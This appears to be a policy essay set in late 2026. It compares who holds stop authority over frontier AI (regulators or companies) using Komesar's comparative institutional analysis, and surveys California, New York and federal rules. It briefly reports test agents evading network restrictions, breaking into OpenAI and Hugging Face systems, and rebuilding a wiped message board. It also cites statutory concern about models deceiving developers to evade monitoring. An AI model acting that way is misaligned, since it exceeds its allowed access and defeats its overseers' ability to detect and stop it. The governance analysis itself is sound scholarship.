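# Who holds power over frontier AI if governments are denied AI safety powers

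## AI safety powers and who has them in December 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of their time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. When one of these companies finishes a model, somebody has to decide whether to sell it to the public, give it to a few chosen customers or keep it internal. For most software this is an ordinary business decision, but it also affects public safety if the model could help a stranger shut down a hospital network.

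Anthropic faced the decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and chose to give it only to a handful of infrastructure providers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* observed that month that no regulator could have demanded this restraint, and that no government could have stopped the company had it chosen otherwise. As a statement about laws written for AI, that was right. (Governments also have older and blunter powers, written for other purposes.)

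AI safety powers are legal powers over frontier AI that lawmakers give to a public body to prevent severe harm. They range from requiring disclosure to halting training. The usual worry about them is repurposing, where an official uses them for some other end, such as punishing critics or favouring a firm. A government that can block dangerous models could use alleged danger as a pretext to block a model because the company's chief executive has annoyed the president.

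The simplest protection is withholding, which means not giving the public body the power. But someone still had to decide about Mythos, and Anthropic did because no regulator could. Officials and executives can therefore both pose a concentration risk, which here means the chance that a few people gain control that others cannot check or reverse, weighted by how bad and how lasting that control would be.

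### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

"Regulating AI" can mean a filing requirement, a ban, or something in between, and an argument against one may not apply to another. This section separates five powers, which differ in what happens when a company refuses to comply.

1. Requiring disclosure. The holder can order a developer to publish its safety procedures, summarise its test results and report accidents. A developer that refuses or lies pays a fine. It can still release whatever it likes, provided that it files the papers.
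2. Testing a model before release. The holder can order the developer to hand the model over so that government scientists can find out what it is able to do. If the scheme is mandatory, a refusal brings a fine or a delay; if it is voluntary, a refusal has no legal consequence. A bad result does not by itself prevent anything, because the tester learns that the model is dangerous and the developer still decides.
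3. Stopping a release. The holder can forbid a developer to offer a model to the public, or order it to withdraw one already on sale. A developer that goes ahead breaks the law, and officials can ask a court to enforce the order. Just Security proposed a version of this in which the regulator steps in only when the developer wants to make the model broadly available, and compared it to the stress tests that banks undergo. The company could go on training the model and using it internally.
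4. Stopping or delaying training. The holder can forbid a training run or suspend one in progress. The sanctions for refusal resemble those for an unlawful release, but the power reaches further, since a model can escape its developer's control, or a thief can steal it, before anyone has released it. Officials also have to know that the run is happening, so the power is worth little without disclosure or inspectors.
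5. Controlling access to computing power. Frontier training takes enormous quantities of specialised chips, which come from a supply chain dominated by a few firms (Just Security lists Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Samsung) and reach developers through a small number of cloud providers. The holder can order those suppliers to serve only developers with a licence. A defiant developer then has nothing to train on.

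Stop authority is the power to block, delay or withdraw a model's training or release, so it covers the third and fourth items on the list. Control of computing power ranks above stop authority because it works even if the developer doesn't obey. It would also be the worst power to see used for other purposes, since an official who controls the chips can deny them to a company without having to argue that a particular model is unsafe.

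### What the states can order

California has the power to require disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological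 or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

A large developer that knows its model is dangerous in this sense doesn't need anyone's permission to use or release it. It must already have published a safety framework explaining how it assesses such risks. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. It must publish a transparency report with a summary of its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" releasing the model, so the public may learn of the danger on the day of release. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents on the statute's list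 involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The act comes closest to restricting releases by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework not to release models above some level of danger, releasing one violates the act. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest "large" company, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The company can also rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act provides for injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangers. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety evaluations and a built-in "kill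 switch".

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Its reporting deadline and penalties are stricter, with 72 hours to report an incident and a maximum penalty that rises to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can add further reporting requirements.

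Under the New York act, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence requirement, but the act gives the office no ground for rejecting a statement because the model is unsafe. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. A company that never files faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs, which a frontier developer could treat as negligible.

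So neither act lets an official halt a release. Just Security reached the same conclusion in April 2026. At that time, California and New York were the only American jurisdictions with enforceable duties for frontier developers, though the European Union's AI Act also binds those companies.

### What Washington can order

The federal government has less power under AI-specific rules than California does. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest training runs and share their safety measures, but President Trump rescinded it. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), as the order is titled, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyberattack and cyberdefence capabilities. The director of the National Security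 Agency then determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. Developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

Goryachev (2026) reported in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that officials went through the finished testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. He described the 30 days as ending at public release, but under the order they end at the earlier handover to partners. Under Section 3(c), the testing provisions cannot be read to authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models, so a developer that declines the test breaks no law.

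That section puts the withholding of AI safety powers in writing, and the order's history shows some of the pressure behind it. Trump had planned to sign a draft on May 21. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he pulled back because the draft would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, adds that he reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

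A legal commentary on Mondaq warned that voluntary participation could become close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and a damaged reputation. That seems plausible for firms that want government contracts. But such pressure is a poor substitute for a legal power, because a company determined to release a model can ignore it, and a company that gives in has no formal order to challenge in court.

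The main federal body for testing models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began under Biden as a counterpart to the safety institutes abroad. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI evaluates models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with the major developers. These evaluations cover more kinds of risk than the executive order does, but CAISI has no more power to compel testing than the order provides. The order does not name CAISI. It gives the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, a consulting role and lets the NSA decide which models it covers.

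No one in the US federal government has an AI-specific power to stop a release or a training run. The United States uses export controls on advanced chips to slow China's progress, but Congress has not enacted a licensing scheme for domestic training runs.

### The refusals of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on September 12, 2026 that the industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Amodei had gone further in June, asking for a law letting officials block or reverse dangerous releases.

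Trump answered on September 13. According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), he cited competition with China, saying that the United States is ahead, that he wants to keep it there, and that "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising things that would not happen. Days later, he accused critics of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres that would mainly benefit China, according to *Trump rejects calls to slow AI development* (Dunya News, 2026).

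Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also cited China and said that losing the lead would be a national security threat. He opposed a moratorium and, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*, said that the companies building the technology have a corporate responsibility to make it safe. Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the company leaders that they set the pace and could slow down without anyone's permission. In a post that Superville and Tang quote, he wrote that if they did not want superintelligence to exist, the simplest thing they could do was agree not to build it.

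The argument about China is that American restrictions slow only Americans. This is a strong objection to stopping training, but a much weaker one to disclosure or a 30-day test, which would delay a developer only a little. Sacks argues that the companies already hold the power. That is true of each company and its own models, but an agreement among all of them is harder because each has to trust its rivals to keep it. The usual argument for withholding safety powers from governments, the fear that they will be repurposed, appears in neither Superville and Tang's account nor Saunders's.

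No one ruled out all regulation, either. Trump said "we can put guardrails" and Johnson wanted "some guardrails", but neither offered specifics. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the administration was studying a kill switch but would like the private sector to run any slowdown. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for decisive action, also without specifics. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, rejected a moratorium too, but wanted a much bigger federal role.

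On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legal duties, so a signatory that skips an audit breaks only a promise. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was weighing whether to make it binding.

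Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November and take control in January 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any such law has to survive a veto from an administration committed to a light touch. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a federal stop authority looks unlikely before the 2028 presidential election unless Trump changes his mind, which a serious accident might bring about.

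State legislatures do not need his signature and could strengthen their own acts in the meantime. The White House also wants to prevent this. Its proposed legislative framework, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would create no new regulatory bodies and would preempt state AI laws, meaning federal law would override them. Congress would have to pass that too, and the new majority has little reason to. If it did, California could lose even its power to require disclosure, because SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

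## Komesar's method for comparing imperfect institutions

Neil Komesar, a legal scholar at the University of Wisconsin, proposed choosing who should decide by comparing how each available institution would really perform. He called this comparative institutional analysis. He spent decades criticising what he called single institutional analysis, which means condemning one institution for its flaws without examining the one that would replace it. Both sides of the debate over giving officials stop authority do this. Opponents describe how officials might misuse it and supporters describe how companies might rush out a dangerous model, but neither side examines the decision-maker it prefers.

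Komesar's examples come mostly from American law on pollution, unsafe products and land use. He did not write about AI, so applying his method to frontier AI extends it.

### From Coase to Komesar

The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who objected to the assumption that the government should step in whenever a market fails. The law professor Cole, in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, treats Coase's short 1964 comment on regulated industries as the starting point of Komesar's work. In the comment, Coase complained that thinking about optimal systems had distracted economists from how the alternatives work in practice. He wrote that people are always "choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures". He had in mind modest choices, such as whether to change an agency's administrative structure or amend a provision in a statute.

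In 1969 Harold Demsetz, another economist, gave the error its best-known name, the "nirvana approach". It means comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal one, and the existing arrangement naturally loses. Cole points out that Demsetz had made the same mistake two years earlier, in a famous article on why societies adopt private property. Demsetz examined the cost of getting people who share a resource to agree on rules for using it. He concluded that private ownership was better, but never estimated the cost of turning the shared resource into private property.

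Komesar built a method on these warnings in two books, *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) and *Law's Limits* (2001). He uses "institutions" to mean the large processes through which a society makes decisions, chiefly markets, political processes and courts. A market counts as an institution even though nobody runs it, because millions of separate purchases together determine what gets made and who gets it. A single corporation usually counts as a participant in these processes.

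Komesar also objected, on practical grounds, that single-institution analysis never ends. When a market fails, reformers hand the problem to the government, and when the government fails too, a new generation of reformers hands it back. *Understanding Global Governance* (Komesar, Maduro and colleagues, 2014) describes a cycle in which each panacea becomes a problem and is then replaced by a repackaged version of an earlier failure.

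### Who takes part, and what it costs them

An analyst following Komesar names the decision and lists the institutions that could actually make it. For each one, she asks who would take part and how much money and effort that would take, and predicts from this whose interests the outcome would favour. Then she compares the predictions and picks the institution that would do least badly. She also needs a goal to judge the institutions by, such as efficiency, equality or liberty, but Komesar doesn't prescribe one. He argues that choosing a goal settles very little, because a legislature told to pursue equality will still respond to whoever takes part in its process.

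Applying Komesar's method mostly means predicting who will participate in a decision. Participation costs are the effort and expense of learning about a decision, organising and influencing it. In a market they include finding out what a product is like; in politics, following a bill and lobbying; and in court, paying lawyers and satisfying the rules on who may sue. Komesar and colleagues think the cost of information is the largest. People tend to take part when their own stake exceeds the cost, so a harm that is large in total may provoke no reaction if each person bears only a little of it.

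Komesar and colleagues illustrate this with product safety, and invented numbers make the argument easier to follow. Suppose a manufacturer sells heaters to a million households. One heater in 10,000 will catch fire and do $100,000 of damage, for a total of 100 fires and $10 million of damage. A safer design would prevent all of the fires and cost the manufacturer $4 million, or $4 a heater. The manufacturer should adopt it. Would any of the three institutions lead it to do so?

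If the decision rests with the market, manufacturers probably won't adopt the safer design. Each household faces an expected loss of $10, and finding out which heaters are safe would take an afternoon, which we can value at $50, so hardly anybody bothers. A manufacturer that adopts the safer design just has a more expensive heater that looks like everyone else's.

The legislature does no better. A bill requiring the safer design is worth $10 to each household, but following the bill and writing to a representative also costs about $50. The manufacturer, with $4 million at stake, will spend $200,000 on lobbyists. Legislators hear only from the manufacturer, so the bill fails, and society is $6 million worse off than if it had passed. The households could pool a dollar each to hire their own lobbyists, but each would benefit from the law whether or not it contributed, so most would leave it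 to the others. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous. Komesar calls the result minoritarian bias, the over-influence of a small group whose members each have a lot at stake.

Courts work differently here, because the people who come to them are actual victims. After the fires, 100 households have each lost $100,000. If a lawsuit costs $30,000 and the odds are good, the households will sue. A manufacturer that expects to pay $10 million in damages will spend $4 million to avoid it, so in this case the courts are the best choice. But that depends on how the harm is distributed. If every heater instead left a $10 scorch mark on the wall, the total damage would be the same and nobody would sue, at least if each household had to bring its own case.

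Majoritarian bias is the excessive influence of a large group over a small one, and it appears when taking part is easy. Suppose a town has 1,000 homeowners and 10 people who own empty lots. A ban on new building would raise the value of each home by $500 and cost each lot owner $100,000. Everyone understands the question, and voting takes $20 worth of time. The ban passes by 1,000 votes to 10, even though the lot owners lose $1 million in total and the homeowners gain only $500,000.

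In both examples, each member of the small group has far more at stake than each member of the large one. The manufacturer wins because an ordinary household would spend more on taking part than it could gain, while the lot owners lose because an ordinary homeowner would spend less than they could gain. So wider participation isn't always an improvement. Komesar and colleagues think majoritarian bias is more likely in small communities, where people find local politics easier to follow.

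None of this requires dishonest officials. A public-spirited official who doesn't know everything has to rely on other people for information, and the people with the most at stake supply most of it. Komesar and colleagues apply this to technical experts as well, since there is nearly always more than one respectable technical position and interest groups can promote the one that suits them. (Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, can begin this way without a bribe.)

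### Why institutions "move together"

Komesar's most useful claim is probably that institutions tend to "move together", meaning that whatever makes one perform badly usually makes the others perform badly too. The main causes are numbers (how many people a problem affects) and complexity (how hard the problem is to understand).

His favourite case shows what happens when both are low. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), residents of upstate New York sued a nearby cement plant over its fumes and asked the state's highest court to stop them. The court found that the plant was worth more than the damage it did to the residents, so it let the plant keep running and ordered the company to compensate them. *Understanding Institutions* (Brescia 2018) explains why Komesar thought the court was better placed to decide than the market or the political process. The market would have required long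 negotiations between the plant and its neighbours, and in politics one side might have had enough influence to win regardless of the merits. With one plant and a few plaintiffs, a court could work out roughly what each side stood to lose.

When thousands of factories pollute the air, rather than one plant, the millions of people who breathe it can't negotiate with all the companies responsible. A lawsuit among them all would be enormously expensive, and the judge would have to resolve scientific disputes that divide specialists. Most voters can't follow the legislation, which gives an advantage to the industries that can. The *Boomer* court suggested that problems on this scale belonged to the political process, but that process has trouble with them for much the same reasons.

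If Komesar is right, an institution's poor handling of a problem is mainly evidence that the problem is hard. It is weak evidence that another institution would do better, because the difficulties that made a legislature perform badly will probably affect the courts too.

However, institutions get worse at different rates, and Komesar and colleagues use those differences to choose between them. If a harder problem turns a good legislature into a mediocre one and a good court into a useless one, the mediocre legislature should decide. The claim that institutions get worse together is a tendency drawn from cases, and it has exceptions. In the heater example, concentrating the damage on 100 households makes the courts effective but doesn't help the market or the legislature, which still face the same uninterested public. But the tendency is a good reason to distrust any argument that infers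 one institution's success from another's failure.

### The dispute with Epstein over takings

Komesar applies the method to an unresolved dispute in his reply to the libertarian legal scholar Richard Epstein. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". If a state takes a field to build a road, it must pay the owner. It is less clear what the state owes if it lets her keep the field but forbids her to build on it.

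Epstein holds that the government must pay a landowner whether it takes all or only part of the owner's interest in the land. He makes an exception for rules that only stop what neighbours could already stop under the common law, such as a nuisance. According to Cole (2005), in *Political Institutions, Judicial Review, and Private Property*, this view would turn most government regulation of private property into takings that require payment, and judges would enforce that requirement.

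If the town in the earlier example had to compensate the lot owners, the ban would cost each homeowner about $1,000 in taxes for a gain of $500, and the homeowners would vote it down. Komesar accepts that compensation could restrain majorities in this way. But Epstein argues that courts should have a larger role because democratic government is flawed, and Komesar asks how well courts would perform in that role.

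One problem is that compensation is the wrong remedy for minoritarian bias. Suppose a resort company persuades a state to forbid building on ten neighbouring plots, which protects the view from its hotel. The company gains $3 million and the ten owners lose $5 million. Without compensation, the owners have every reason to fight. With it, the state pays them off and the $5 million falls on a million taxpayers at $5 each, none of whom will fight over $5. The company pays no more than anyone else and has lost its only serious opponents. As Cole reports the objection, compensation in such cases spreads the cost among taxpayers when it should fall on those who benefit, and so encourages interest groups to ask for more. (Cole's two articles disagree about whether Epstein was worried mainly about majorities or about interest groups. The objection matters more if it was interest groups.)

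The other problem is that local, state and federal bodies make far more decisions about land than American courts could review. Komesar thought that hearing all the claims Epstein's rule would generate would require a judiciary so large that its character would change, and that this might provoke a political backlash against the courts.

The Supreme Court has since tried a limited version of the idea. David Lucas bought two seaside lots near Charleston, South Carolina, in 1986, and two years later the state passed a law to limit beach erosion that barred him from building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) the court sided with him, ruling that a state owes compensation when it prohibits all commercially viable development. It made an exception for uses that would have been a nuisance anyway. To apply the exception, judges must decide whether building on a beach is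 harmful, which depends on the changing science of erosion.

Komesar and colleagues point out that Lucas's was an easy case because he could build nothing. Had the state let him build a small house, a judge would have had to calculate his loss from the restriction and subtract what he gained from similar restrictions on his neighbours. No court system could do that for every zoning rule. So the courts have mostly kept to total bans, and very severe partial restrictions go without compensation or review. The case also completes one of the cycles Komesar complained about. In *Boomer*, a court had recommended the political process for problems too large for judges, and in *Lucas* a court took such problems back in reaction to the failings of that process.

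Komesar called land regulation corrupt, excessive and repressive, but still concluded that it might be "the best of bad alternatives".

Cole tested the argument against evidence from Britain, where courts have no constitutional power to overturn a statute or order compensation for one that takes property. If judges were what restrained governments, British owners should be much worse off than American ones, but Cole found only marginal differences. This supports Komesar's view that courts are not essential, but it also suggests that he was too pessimistic about politics. The finding fits better with the economist William Fischel's argument that property owners can generally protect their interests in the political process, especially at the state and national levels. Two countries are a small sample, and Cole acknowledges that his evidence may not show which arrangement is best, but comparing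 them did more to settle the question than listing more faults of legislatures would have.

### Objections to the method

Scholars who do comparative institutional analysis disagree about what an institution is. Cole contrasts Komesar with Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate who studied how communities manage shared resources. Ostrom used the word for the rules people follow, and called a courtroom or a legislature an "action arena", where people make decisions under those rules. A reformer who thinks of institutions as decision-makers will look for a better decision-maker, while one who thinks of them as rules may keep the existing decision-maker and change how it works. Ostrom drew on dozens of case studies to find eight conditions under which shared ownership tends to succeed.

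Cole regards the two approaches as compatible, because Komesar wanted to choose between decision-makers and Ostrom mainly wanted to explain why some arrangements work. That seems right, but Ostrom's approach adds alternatives to compare. A regulator whose orders last indefinitely is a different option from one whose orders lapse unless a court renews them, and one of the two could be much safer.

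Brescia thinks markets, politics and courts are too coarse a set of categories for modern problems. His example is *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 Supreme Court case in which states sued the federal Environmental Protection Agency for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. Komesar's scheme would put both the states and the agency under "political process", though they wanted opposite things. Brescia identifies seven further dimensions, including differences between levels of government, differences of interest, the dependence of institutions on one another, and change over time. Shaffer, in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, adds that Komesar doesn't explicitly deal with the central role of administrative agencies in modern government. That is a serious gap for anyone using the method to judge a proposed regulator.

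Komesar partly anticipated this in *Imperfect Alternatives*, where he wrote that there was "no magic about these categories" and that others could divide institutions to suit their own subjects. So his method allows finer categories, but they add more institutions to investigate, and investigating them is the hard part of the method.

Shaffer, who admires Komesar, says that the comparison is "empty" without facts about how real institutions work. He gives tariffs as an example. Economists usually attribute them to minoritarian bias, because a few producers gain while every shopper pays slightly more. But removing a tariff can cause severe losses for a few people so that everyone else can buy cheaper goods, which looks like majoritarian bias. Komesar's theory allows both descriptions, so choosing between them requires finding out who lobbied, how much the losers lost and whether anyone compensated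 them, which Shaffer says typically doesn't happen. He also warns against explaining everything by incentives, because an agency or a court develops habits of thought that persist after the incentives have changed.

This makes the method laborious, and some critics doubt that it is worth the effort. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule agrees that the choice of institution depends on facts, but thinks that judges will never be able to establish them. He would have judges follow the plain text of a statute and, where the text is ambiguous, leave its meaning to agencies or legislatures. That would be simpler, but it is also a choice between institutions, made once for every case and on the same thin evidence. Shaffer notes that another scholar, William Eskridge, accused Vermeule of "agency nirvana", which is Demsetz's complaint applied to an idealised view of agencies.

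The critics are right that the method rarely gives a definite answer. Komesar and colleagues admit that their book offers few answers, and they expect most choices between institutions to be close. They do conclude that states are generally the best political structure for global governance, but they call this conclusion qualified and paradoxical, because the failings of states create the need for global governance. The method is still useful in a debate where bad arguments are common, because it is better at exposing them than at choosing between institutions.

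A comparison can also go out of date as soon as somebody acts on it. Shaffer discusses work by Eskridge and others on how institutions react to one another. For example, a legislature may override a court's decision, and the officials who carry out a law may understand the problem differently from the people who wrote it. An analyst who compares two institutions as they are today can easily miss how each would behave after gaining or losing a power.

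### Applying the method to frontier AI

The same logic applies readily to AI. The fear that officials would use stop authority for other purposes is a reason to withhold it only if the default holder, meaning whoever decides when no regulator is allowed to, would do better. Likewise, a company's recklessness is a reason to have a regulator only if the regulator would be less reckless, or at least easier to correct.

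Komesar's categories fit frontier AI less well. His market consists of very many buyers and sellers, but a few executives inside one company can decide whether to release a frontier model, and saying that "the market" decides obscures their role. A foreign government doesn't fit neatly into the three categories either, nor does a stranger who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. The heater example also relied on victims who sue afterwards and a manufacturer that can pay them, but a company whose model caused a large enough disaster could not pay.

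The two biases help predict whose interests a decision will favour, but not whether anyone could undo it, and concentration risk depends heavily on that. A biased legislature that faces an election in two years may be less dangerous than a fair-minded executive whom nobody can remove. So a comparison of the possible holders of power over AI has to establish how each of them gets control, what they can do with it, what checks them, and where those checks fail.

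## Does withholding a power remove control or move it?

A president with no authority to block AI models can't block one out of spite, but if somebody else ends up with the same control, that person could misuse it too. People who want to withhold a safety power tend to assume that the control won't exist if no official is given it. Whether it passes to somebody else instead depends partly on what "control" means.

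### What it takes to control a model

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. The definition also requires the person to have something to lose by failing to act. That kind of accountability is better treated separately, as a check on control, because a dictator who could switch off every data centre in his country would have a great deal of control over AI even if he had nothing to lose. Effective control means having the four abilities in practice, whatever the law provides.

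Owning an AI system does not guarantee control over it. OpenAI owned the AI agents it was testing between May and July 2026 and had the right to turn them off. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the agents got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Until then, OpenAI's right to stop the agents was of little use because it didn't know what it needed to stop. When OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, they built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

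Market share is also a poor guide to who controls frontier AI. A company controls only its own models, even if it has most of the world's customers. If a company with no customers had trained the most dangerous model in existence and kept it for internal use, it would control that model.

Influence changes what a decision-maker wants to do, but the decision-maker can still refuse. David Sacks reportedly helped persuade Trump to pull back the May draft of his executive order, but Trump could have ignored him. Independent evaluators also have influence without control, since they can examine a model and warn about it but can't stop it. Influence becomes control when refusing would do the decision-maker too much harm, as when a developer's only chip supplier makes a request.

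A regulator can also fail the test of effective control, if it has the authority to order a stop but no official would dare to use it. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns about it for years. It never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The test applies both to a developer's control over its model and to everyone else's control over the developer. A company could control its model very well and still be dangerous if nobody outside the company could detect, challenge, stop or reverse what it chose to do.

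### The argument that control moves

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will decide whether to train and release frontier models.
2. If a regulator may not decide, a default holder will.
3. The default holder's control is also concentrated and weakly checked.
4. So the fear that a regulator would misuse the power cannot by itself justify withholding it.

The conclusion is Komesar's warning against single-institution analysis, applied to an AI regulator. Each of the premises is open to challenge.

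### Could a moratorium leave nobody in control?

If a ban on training frontier models worked, nobody would be deciding whether to release them, because there would be none to release.

Lifland (2026), of the research nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues for a temporary pause in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response to Dario Amodei's latest proposals. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks an American slowdown would not be enough by itself, because getting the risks very low will take many years and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

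This plan needs somebody powerful at every stage. Someone has to order American companies to stop and catch those that don't, and the international deal requires even more power. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of how such a deal might go, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act decisively.

A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes what enforcement would involve. Governments could read nearly all AI computing, and the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI chips but would lose their own by doing so. Consumers would get some computing that keeps no record of what they type, capped worldwide at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The cap on computing without that protection is 100 billion, a million times higher. When American and Chinese regulators disagree about a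 new training technique, the US president phones Xi Jinping, and they bargain and threaten until one gives way.

One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that the plan would still work with a much larger share of private computing. That may well be true, but the argument is about which powerful institutions would be least bad. Another commenter thought that only a complete halt could avoid concentrating power, because whoever carried out a milder plan would always gain by dropping its safeguards. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls a complete and permanent halt "Plan S" and says the project prefers Plan A, which lets research on aligning and controlling AI continue.

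A complete halt to AI development also needs enforcement. A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body to monitor development and enforce a ban on large-scale training. Penalties could include sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes a body that could cut off access to computing power. The proposal also gives states their own ways to halt dangerous activity, partly to guard against tyranny by that body.

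The moratorium objection is right that the power to forbid a technology is smaller than the power to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could stop things but not run them. Inspectors who enforced a ban on superintelligence could abuse their access to data centres, but they wouldn't have a superintelligence, and if the ban worked, neither would anyone else. For someone who mainly fears a dictator with a superintelligence, that would greatly reduce the risk of concentrated power.

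If a legislature refuses to create the authority to stop AI training, companies still decide which models to train. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with letting the government block models, but supports it because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks of their own activities in the public interest.

### Power can be added as well as transferred

The claim that a default holder takes over suggests that power is a fixed quantity, so whatever an official gains, somebody else loses. Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, comes close to this view. Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, was reviewing a textbook whose author thought government should mostly leave the economy alone. He wrote that if the law took control of a factory from its owner and gave it to public officials or a union, it "would merely transfer the constraining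 power to a different set of persons". He allowed that people might end up with more practical freedom or less.

In Hale's example, officials run the factory instead of the owner, whereas an official with stop authority can only block releases. Suppose a developer finishes ten models in a year and voluntarily holds back two. An official reviews the other eight and blocks two, one because it is dangerous and one because the company's chief executive criticised the president. The developer now needs the official's approval to release a model, but it still chooses what to build and can still hold a model back. Withholding the official's power would change what happens to two of the ten models, and the public would get both the dangerous one and the harmless one.

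A government veto over AI releases lets two parties prevent a release where only the developer could before. The official who holds the veto can also use it as leverage, for example by approving a model on condition that it gives more flattering answers about the president. Describing regulation as a transfer of power omits this drawback.

But a veto also limits what any one party can do alone, which probably matters more for the risk of concentrated power. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require "two keys" for irreversible decisions. This protection fails if the two keyholders collude. An official who approves a favoured company's models and blocks its rivals' would give that company more power than it could have won in an unregulated market.

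Withholding can also leave some control with nobody. Each developer can slow its own work and none can slow the others, whereas a regulator could slow them all at once. If lawmakers withhold that power, no company inherits it. Lifland's group has tried to estimate how much difference one such power would make. Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors. According to the group's model, a waiting period that started in January 2027 and covered every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. (These are medians of very wide distributions.)

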